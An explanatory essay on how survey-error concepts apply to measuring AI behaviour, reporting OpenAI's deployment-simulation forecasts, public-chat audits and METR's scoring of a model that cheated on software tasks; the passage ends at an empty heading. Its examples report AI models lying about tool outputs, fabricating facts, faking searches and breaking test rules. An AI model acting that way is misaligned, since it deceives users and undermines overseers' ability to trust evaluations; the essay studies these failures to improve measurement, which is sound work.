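# Sources of bias in data from AI systems' self-reports and evaluation transcripts

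## How surveys go wrong, and what corresponds in tests of AI systems

Researchers who study the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems work mostly with self-reports and transcripts. A self-report is any statement by a system about its own behaviour, traits, reasons or states. A transcript is the stored record of one conversation or one run (a single attempt at a task or question), including the prompts, the outputs, the calls to software tools and sometimes the written reasoning. Developers, government institutes and academics use these data to draw conclusions about how a system will behave once the public uses it. The data are selective and imperfect, as survey data are for a population, and survey researchers have spent decades working out how surveys go wrong.

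A researcher who wants to know how often an assistant deceives its users can ask the assistant or read its transcripts. If asked, the assistant will probably give some answer, but the answer may depend more on its training text or the wording of the question than on anything it has done, and it may have no access to the frequency of its own deceptions. A researcher who instead calculates the share of transcripts that are deceptive has to choose which transcripts to read, what to do with conversations that the assistant broke off, and where an honest mistake ends and deception begins. Both methods produce a percentage, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone how much the researcher's choices affected it.

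### Total survey error

Total survey error is the difference between a quantity in a population and a sample survey's estimate of it, according to *data quality and total survey error*, a lecture from the UK's National Centre for Research Methods (NCRM). The lecture credits the concept to Robert Groves's 1989 book on survey errors and costs, while *The total survey error framework*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, dates its beginnings to the 1940s. The framework has no single standard form. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) summarises a version from a 2009 textbook by Groves and colleagues, which divides the errors into those of representation (which cases end up in the data) and those of measurement (what the data reveal about each case).

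Representation starts with the target population, all the cases about which the researcher wants a conclusion, and the sampling frame, the list from which cases can be drawn. Coverage error occurs where the two do not match. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) distinguishes undercoverage, where the frame omits members of the population, from overcoverage, where it includes outsiders, such as business numbers in a telephone list meant for households. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for reweighting biased samples, describes a magazine that mispredicted an election after drawing up its frame without regard to who the voters were. Coverage error exists before anyone draws a sample, so examining every case in the frame would not remove it.

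Sampling error arises because the researcher examines only some of the frame. Some of this error is random, but it can also be systematic if the design gives some members of the frame a lower chance of selection than others.

Non-response is the failure of a selected case to yield a usable answer. *Total Survey Error framework*, a course chapter, writes the resulting bias as the mean among respondents minus the mean in the whole sample. A little algebra turns this into something more useful:

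non-response bias = (share of non-respondents) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

Suppose a researcher gives an assistant 1,000 prompts and it refuses 200 of them. It deceives in 5% of the 800 conversations that go ahead, and would have deceived in 25% of the others. The recorded deception rate is 5%, but the rate for the full sample would have been 9%, so the bias is 0.2 × (5 − 25) = −4 percentage points. Refusals, however frequent, bias the recorded rate only if the refused prompts differ from the rest, in which case even a low refusal rate can cause considerable bias.

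Adjustment error, the last error of representation, can arise when survey researchers try to correct an unrepresentative sample. They reweight the data so that under-represented groups count for more, but the weights can be wrong. Sen and colleagues describe an attempt to reconcile polls on presidential approval with Twitter posts by weighting the polls to match Twitter's users. The two measures still did not align, perhaps because people who tweet about the president are not typical Twitter users.

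On the measurement side, a question lacks validity when its wording captures something other than the concept the researcher meant to measure. Response error can occur even with a good question, because people may not remember the answer or want to give it. In an example from the NCRM lecture, a respondent reports four trips abroad but has forgotten a day in Amsterdam, so the true value is five and the error is one. Processing error occurs after collection, when staff clean the data or sort free-text answers into categories.

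### Bias, variance and the size of each component

Any of these errors can be systematic or random. Bit by Bit explains the difference by imagining 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. The bias is the gap between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value; the variance measures how widely the estimates scatter. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, combines them:

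mean squared error = bias² + variance

An unbiased procedure can therefore be worse than a biased one. If an unbiased procedure's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, its mean squared error is 25. A procedure whose estimates are 2 points too low on average, but have a standard deviation of only 1 point, has a mean squared error of 2² + 1² = 5.

Collecting more data of the same kind reduces variance but not bias. Suppose an assistant deceives its users in 10% of conversations, and the grader (the person or model that labels each transcript) catches 70% of the deceptions and raises no false alarms. The estimate will then average 7%. With 100 randomly chosen conversations, the standard error is about 2.6 points, and the usual 95% interval, from roughly 2% to 12%, contains the true value. With 10,000 conversations, the interval shrinks to between 6.5% and 7.5%, which excludes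 the true value. Correcting for selection would not help, because the conversations were already chosen at random. *Big data, big problems* (2021) similarly points out that a popular measure of selection bias in large COVID-19 surveys does not account for measurement error.

For a long time it was hard to judge how large the components are in practice, because separate literatures studied coverage, non-response and measurement using measures that could not be compared. Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026) put every component on one scale in *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They compared more than two decades of answers from the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, the official source of US income and poverty statistics, with linked administrative records. The comparison covered eighteen variables on income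 and the receipt of government benefits, and for nearly half of them the bias exceeds 40%.

Most of that bias comes from people who take part and received a benefit but fail to report it, rather than from people who decline to take part. The earlier *An Empirical Total Survey Error Decomposition Using Data Combination* (Meyer and Mittag, 2019) also found measurement error to be by far the largest source. The false answers also affect the treatment of non-response, because missing values are filled in using respondents' answers and so carry the same underreporting.

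Meyer and colleagues report both net bias and absolute error, which can differ. If one household overstates its income by $1,000 and another understates it by $1,000, the net bias is zero and the absolute error is $2,000. In the survey data, absolute error has tended to rise over time even where net bias held steady. A grader could likewise miss some deceptions and flag an equal number of honest mistakes. The overall rate would be right, but many individual labels would be wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to read the flagged cases.

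The percentages are specific to American income data, and there is no reason to expect the same ones in tests of AI systems. The method could also be used in those tests, but it needs a validation sample, a set of cases for which a more trustworthy measurement exists. For the American data, administrative records provided that measurement. Without a validation sample, a researcher can count refusals exactly but can't tell how many of the recorded answers are false, which was the bigger problem in the American data.

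### The terms carried over to AI

Several groups have adapted the framework to AI, mostly for other purposes. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* sketches a "Total Machine Learning Error" model that traces how errors in training data lead to biased predictions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews work on synthetic respondents, which are language models that answer questionnaires in place of people. The review includes a version of total survey error that attributes mistakes to stages in the design of the simulation. In that work, people's answers are the true values, and error is the difference between those answers and the model's. When the AI system is the subject, the true value is its own behaviour, and a self-report can describe that behaviour inaccurately even if it sounds entirely human.

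| Survey term | In a survey of people | In tests of an AI system | How it can distort the deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | All adults in a country | All future uses of the released system | Next year's users bring tasks that today's tests lack |
| Sampling frame | Telephone list or population register | A set of prompts, or a store of logged conversations | The prompts concern fraud, while most users want help with homework |
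| Respondent | A person | A model under given settings | An update changes the model between test and release |
| Non-response | A refusal, or nobody at home | A refusal, a crash, an unreadable output or a disqualified run | The assistant refuses the prompts on which it would have deceived |
| Interviewer | The person who asks the questions | The prompt and the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools | The harness ends each run before a false claim would come up |
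| Coder | The clerk who sorts free-text answers | The grader | The grader counts honest mistakes as deception |

The comparison between surveys and tests of AI systems is weakest for the respondent. A model can be asked the same question a thousand times, starting fresh each time, and its answers may vary, whereas a person has one set of opinions on a given day, however unsettled, and would not sit through the repetition. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, lists other influences on an AI system's behaviour besides the model itself, including the training, the prompting, the infrastructure and the application built on top. Changing any of these may, for statistical purposes, create a new respondent. The task force holds that the total survey error framework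 still applies to AI, provided that researchers adapt it to models whose output varies, whose workings are opaque and whose suppliers update them without warning.

An interviewer's manner can influence an answer, but a harness also determines what the system can do. An assistant without an email tool can't send a misleading email, so its transcripts will make it look better behaved.

Refusals are also hard to classify, because whether one counts as missing data depends on what the study measures. A refusal is missing data in a study of how often an assistant deceives, but it is a result in a study of whether the assistant helps with dangerous requests.

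Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that labelling data resembles answering a survey. Survey respondents have to understand the question, retrieve relevant information, form a judgement and fit it to the options on offer, and they take shortcuts at every step. Human labellers seem to do the same. In one experiment the paper describes, people flagged more tweets as hateful or offensive when the two labels appeared on separate screens than when they appeared on the same one. In another study, people flagged fewer of the tweets that came later in the sequence. A graded transcript therefore reflects two response processes, the system's and the grader's, and an error in either ends up in the same column of the dataset.

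### Transcripts as digital traces

People give questionnaire answers because a researcher asked for them. Sen and colleagues built their error framework, TED-On, for digital traces, such as the posts, likes and page views that people leave on online platforms. These weren't produced to answer a research question, so the researcher has to start from what the platform stores and then work out what it might measure.

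Self-reports are like questionnaire answers, while transcripts are mostly closer to traces, which are records of behaviour that weren't made for the study. Logs of production traffic record the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released system, such as asking for help with a tax form. Most test transcripts come from checking whether the system can do a particular task, such as repairing a program. A researcher who later searches either kind of record for deception has to build the measure after the fact. A test written to tempt a system into deceiving is a mixed case, because the researcher controls the situation but the behaviour is still open-ended and somebody has to interpret it.

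Traces such as tweets have one large advantage over surveys. People who do not know they are being studied have no reason to present themselves better for a researcher, and the researcher sees what they do rather than what they claim to do. Transcripts share this advantage only while the system does not recognise that it is being tested. The disadvantage of traces is that researchers can misread them. Sen and colleagues use the example of presidential approval. Pollsters ask whether the president is doing a good job, whereas a friendly tweet about him may concern his family or his golf. False statements in a transcript pose the same problem of validity, because some are deceptions and others are errors that the system had no means of detecting, and the text often looks identical.

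Keyword searches can also bias a sample. Someone who collects web searches containing the keyword "Trump" will pick up queries about playing a trump card and miss those that mention only "the president". Filtering can remove the irrelevant queries later, but recovering the missed ones requires collecting the data again. Similarly, a researcher who searches a million transcripts for words such as "lie" or "pretend" will pick up irrelevant transcripts and miss deceptions that contain none of those words, which may be the ones most worth finding.

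Some of the other errors in TED-On apply almost directly to tests of AI systems. A platform's design shapes behaviour. Twitter's character limit shaped how people wrote, and a harness's step limit will shape how an agent works. A spam filter with many false positives removes genuine posts, and a rule for discarding faulty runs can remove genuine misbehaviour. Very active users dominate a sample of tweets because they write more of them, and a sample of chat messages will similarly over-represent the assistant's heaviest users.

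### What is the sampled unit?

That last problem comes from sampling traces when the conclusion is about users. Tests of AI systems have the same ambiguity at more levels. A study with 5,000 transcripts may have 5,000 prompts, or 50 prompts with 100 runs each, and may cover one model or twenty.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for tests of language models in software engineering, sets out the basic model. For a prompt p, a model m and a configuration c, each run yields one realisation of a random variable Y(p,m,c), which some metric then turns into a score. The evaluator wants a property of the distribution of scores, such as its mean, and which property that is depends on the unit of analysis. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of scatter: prediction noise, which appears when the same question gets different answers on repetition, and data noise,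 which comes from having this set of questions and not another. The variances add. With N questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions) / N + (average variance within a question) / (N × K)

Running each prompt more times reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of prompts. Suppose an assistant is given 50 prompts, 100 times each, and deceives every time on five of them and never on the other 45. Its deception rate is 10%. Someone who treats the 5,000 runs as independent will report a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is wrong both for a claim about these 50 prompts and for a claim about all the prompts of this kind that users might write. For the 50 prompts alone, the standard error is zero, because every repetition of the test would give the same result. For all prompts of this kind,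 the sample size is 50 and the standard error is about 4.2 points.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the same distinction in its *New Report*, which separates benchmark accuracy, the performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. It gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark but not across the wider universe of questions. NIST also found two sets of reasoning problems on which its models averaged about 83%, but with different patterns of variation. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but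 did better on some questions than on others. On problems about logical fallacies, their results varied more between attempts at the same question. Repeating the test would therefore improve the estimate more for the fallacy problems, while adding new questions would improve it more for the table problems.

A ranking can depend on the choice of unit. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), the models look clearly distinguishable when each observation counts as a separate unit. This generally understates the uncertainty, because answers to questions within one subject tend to be correlated. When whole subjects are the unit, the intervals overlap, and any of three models could rank fourth.

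The models tested are seldom a sample from a larger population. Evaluators choose them because they are new or popular, or because a client has paid for the test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) accordingly treats questions and prompts as random draws and models as fixed choices when separating the sources of error in graded tests. Even 5,000 transcripts from one assistant provide only one observation for a claim about AI assistants in general.

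## Forecasting ChatGPT's misbehaviour from past conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer can't know exactly what the public will ask it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can base its forecasts on real conversations with earlier models and check those forecasts once the new model is in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for a series of ChatGPT models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their study is probably the clearest test so far of coverage and sampling error in AI evaluation.

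### Replaying old conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, starts with a real conversation between a user and an earlier model. The team cuts the conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. GPT-5 Thinking then grades each reply using a fixed prompt for each category of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the team grades real conversations with the new model the same way and compares the two rates.

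For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the team tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as sexual material or help with violent crime. The other nine include "lying about tools" (misreporting or inventing the output of a tool) and "fabricated facts" (presenting something as true when the model's written reasoning indicates otherwise). All of them are rare, with rates after release of about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

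The team sampled users' messages uniformly, so a conversation with forty messages was forty times as likely to be selected as a conversation with one. This suits estimates of a rate per reply, but a rate per user could be quite different. The simulation also stops after a single reply, so it leaves out any change in what users write when they talk to a different model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

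Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, the study can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader missed half of all lies about tools, both before and after release, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 would match an outcome of 100 even though the true rate was 200. The comparison tests whether the team chose the right conversations and ran the model realistically.

### What the frame leaves out

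The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They date from August 2025 to March 2026, and all involve the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The frame excludes:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- temporary chats
- ChatGPT Enterprise
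- the API, through which other companies build products on the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments, which the processing software couldn't handle.

This is undercoverage, and an accurate forecast doesn't rule out bias from it, because the outcomes come from the same filtered traffic as the forecasts. A forecast can be exactly right for that traffic and still wrong for ChatGPT as a whole. People who opt out or use temporary chats may well discuss more sensitive topics, in which case the published rates would be too low for some categories, but the study has no data on them. Leaving out Codex and the API is more serious, because models there more often act on files and networks.

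### Past failures as a sample

The usual alternative is to test a new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, the company uses such "Challenging Prompts" for launch decisions and for the safety reports it publishes with each model. OpenAI selected the prompts from real traffic for that reason, so they are useful for stress tests but can't directly estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 16.9% of the challenging prompts on violence, more than a thousand times the rate of 0.0137% of replies in real use.

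To give these prompts a fair chance, Williams and colleagues converted their failure rates into forecasts. For each category they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on challenging prompts) + β

They then read off the value for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line with two free parameters, and the conversion assumes that the relation between hard and ordinary prompts stays the same from model to model. For non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the challenging prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000, about the same as for the previous model. A newer model can improve on the prompts where older models failed and still not improve much elsewhere.

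### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Challenging Prompts exist for nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three successive releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

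Part of the gap comes from extremism, where no model failed any of the Challenging Prompts. Those prompts therefore predicted no change three times, and each tie counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 comparisons and the Challenging Prompts in 7. The ties are still a weakness, since a test that every model passes can't be used to predict problems, but the 10 remaining comparisons provide little evidence. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

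The team also compared the forecast rates with the outcomes. Over 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. The correlation is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because sexual content is always far more common than extremism, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcomes. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, but reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

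The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Simulation forecast | Challenging Prompts forecast | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | none | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
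| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance. One was that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score for a forecast p, when K of N replies turn out bad, was

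−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where lower is better. Common categories weigh heavily in this formula. The simulation lost on fabricated facts almost exactly what it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

In the study, the simulation did better where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 such categories. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works best. Looking only at these categories also favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them. Still, the simulation gives warnings, some of them correct, while a no-change forecast never gives any. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by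 a factor of three.

The simulation's rates were better than those from the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but this result is also less reliable than the p-value suggests. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and those did not beat the Challenging Prompts significantly (p = 0.13). It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later it found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better. Because the outcomes were already known by then, the team says in the paper that the final result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

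The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the other errors were much smaller. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and one was correct to the first decimal place.

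### The test environment or the conversations?

A forecast can go wrong because the new model's users behave differently from the old one's, or because the simulation doesn't run the model as ChatGPT does. To separate the two, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between those replies and the real ones must come from the test environment, apart from chance. The team then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own users' conversations with its simulated replies in GPT-5.2's, which isolates the change in the conversations. The two ratios multiply:

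forecast / real rate = (environment ratio) × (conversation ratio)

They can also cancel. If the environment halves the rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be perfect by accident.

The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between its sampling software and ChatGPT's, which it has since fixed. In survey terms, the sample was reasonably good and the largest errors came from the interviewer, much as false answers distorted the American income data more than non-response did.

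The choice of conversations can still make a forecast less accurate. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out a few months apart and did broadly similar things, so the factor of 2.5 may not hold for a model that brings in new kinds of users or tools. Traffic also changes while a model stays the same. In the typical category, rates varied more within one deployment than between successive models, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions complicate that comparison. The GPT-5.2 conversations used for the forecast ended on 31 January and the GPT-5.4 measurements began on 12 March, so more recent conversations might have improved the forecast.

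Realistic test environments are much harder to build when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that depend on files and servers that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When this second model had no extra help, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% when the second model had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A figure of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the sessions apart. In a similar, earlier check of ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 classified simulated ones as tests about as rarely as real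 ones.

### Public conversations instead of company logs

Only OpenAI has its full ChatGPT logs, but an outside auditor could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. WildChat represents ChatGPT use in 2026 imperfectly because it is old and people who agree to publish their conversations probably leave out their most private questions. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

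Williams and colleagues had three models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent company data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor with WildChat can therefore tell common failures from rare ones, but will often be wrong about which of two successive models is worse.

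The errors are largest where the old conversations differ most from current use. Sheahan and Carroll tested five models and marked six misalignment categories as closely tied to agents and tools, including calculator hacking and lying about tools. Errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme values probably account for that figure, since the mean error over all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6. Poor coverage would produce larger errors in these categories, because WildChat contains hardly any work with agents and tools.

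Rankings across companies were much more stable. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This may be because the WildChat results reflect a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or because Petri's total scores mostly reflect ordinary failures such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and if it is the second, the agreement is little evidence about serious misbehaviour.

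### Failures too rare to sample

Even a perfect frame leaves sampling error, and for rare failures it can be overwhelming. Suppose a researcher examines n independent conversations and finds no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if no failures appear in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This bound is 3 per 100,000 after 100,000 conversations and 3 per million after a million. At 3 per million, an assistant that writes 100 million replies a day could still fail 300 times a day.

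The rule of three requires independent draws from the right population, so repeated runs of the same prompt can't be counted separately in n. It also assumes that the grader would have noticed any failure. If the grader catches only 70% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n. The bound doesn't apply to conversations outside the set that was sampled from.

Now take a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The probability that it appears at least once in a simulation of a million is

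1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

The developer would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one failure in 200,000 messages. Chance also affects estimates of rates above that limit. The forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism corresponds to only two or three bad replies in 200,000, so one more or fewer would have changed it considerably.

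People need to see a new kind of misbehaviour more than once to recognise the pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a type that occurs in 0.00286% of them should appear about 20 times, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers found no new type in GPT-5.4's real traffic and concluded that none existed above that rate. Their assumption about the audit is the weak point, because the evidence for it is that the audit detected calculator hacking when run in hindsight on a simulation of GPT-5.1, and calculator hacking was common in that model.

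For rarer failures, the paper proposes stratified sampling. The researcher divides the conversations into groups (strata), takes more from the groups where failures are likely, and then weights each group by its share of real traffic:

overall rate = sum over strata of (share of traffic × failure rate in the stratum)

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations as risky. The model fails in 1 in 1,000 of those and in 1 in a million of the rest, so the overall rate is about 11 per million. A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one failure. If the researcher instead takes 50,000 conversations from each group, the flagged half will contain about 50 failures. That is 500 per million across the whole sample, which is far too high, but multiplying the flagged group's failure rate by its 1% share of traffic gives 10 per million. This correction doesn't work for the Challenging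 Prompts, because nobody knows what share of real traffic each of them represents.

The remedy depends heavily on the classifier. In the example, the 50,000 unflagged conversations will probably contain no failures, in which case the rule of three gives an upper bound of 60 per million on their failure rate, several times the estimated total. Oversampling the risky group therefore makes a known problem easier to measure but does little to rule out an unknown one. Good signals of risk are also hard to find. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour, so sampling them would find only about twice as many failures for the same amount of reading. OpenAI has also introduced LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select conversations worth evaluating.

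Another approach changes the model instead of the conversations. Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a safe model fails by mixing it with a variant that has had less safety training and fails often, then extrapolating from the mixtures' failure rates to the safe model's. They report that for Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this takes a thirtieth of the runs that plain sampling needs. The extrapolation will mislead if the safe model's rare failures differ in kind from the variant's common ones.

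### Invented questions and real ones

Many developers have no past conversations and have a language model write the test questions. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, examined how this affects coverage. The chatbot they were building for a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology looks up the relevant web page before it answers. A Google tool generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and a survey of 89 students yielded another 322.

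The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones, while questions about thesis procedures were five times as common in the generated set. Almost half of the students' questions could not be answered from any single document, because they needed live or personal information or were too vague. The generated set contained no such questions, so it could not test whether the chatbot would respond that it had no answer.

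All three versions of the search software did much worse on the students' questions than on the invented ones. The correct page was among the first five results for 82–90% of the invented questions and for 53–55% of the students' answerable ones. Always returning the five most requested pages would have done as well as the best version. The students asked 165 answerable questions. Sample size doesn't explain the gap, because random subsets of 165 invented questions never scored below 82% with the version that did best on the full invented set.

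Kucia and Gawlik also say that the ranking reverses. The version that combined keyword search with search by meaning was the slowest and did best on invented questions, but on the students' questions it returned 87 correct results, against 90 for search by meaning alone. That difference is too small to establish a reversal, but it does suggest that the slower version's advantage had disappeared. The students' questions are also an imperfect sample of what people would ask a chatbot, since people answering a survey may write less.

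Invented questions can be representative. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a Microsoft system that labels each real request by properties such as intent, tone and length, and keeps only the labels, so that nobody has to read the requests. On a scale where 0 means no better than a random reshuffle and 1 means identical proportions, Microsoft's hand-made test set for an Excel assistant scored 0.284 against real traffic. A set that a model wrote to match the real proportions scored 0.917. The assistant's average accuracy grade was 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the matched one, so the old set had probably made the assistant look better than it was. The match is high partly because the system generates the questions from the same labels it uses to measure the match. The new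 set could still miss kinds of requests that none of the labels describe.

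## Three scores for one model: METR's disqualified runs

Test results can be hard to score even when the questions are well chosen. In June, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model broke the rules of the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR calls this cheating, and its estimate of what the model can do depends heavily on how it scores the runs in which the model cheated.

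### The 50% time horizon

METR reports its results as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The measure comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes them about 56 minutes, for example, while a difficult job of speeding up a program takes eight hours. METR then runs the model on every task, currently six times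 each, and records each run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. For a task of length h, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is one half.

The curve is an average, and success rates on individual tasks can be far from it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So, as with repeated prompts, extra runs of the same task often add little information.

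METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its January 2026 task suite, in which only 31 of 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version of the suite adds much longer tasks.

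### Three rules, three estimates

METR normally counts cheating as failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the time horizon under two other rules.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these scores a robust measurement. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work. The interval for the standard rule is also wide, but that isn't unusual for a recent model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. It was that wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little basis for an upper limit.

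METR based its conclusion about risk on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This approach is reasonable, but the scores would be weaker evidence if the model also broke the rules on those benchmarks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

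### Why discarding runs isn't neutral

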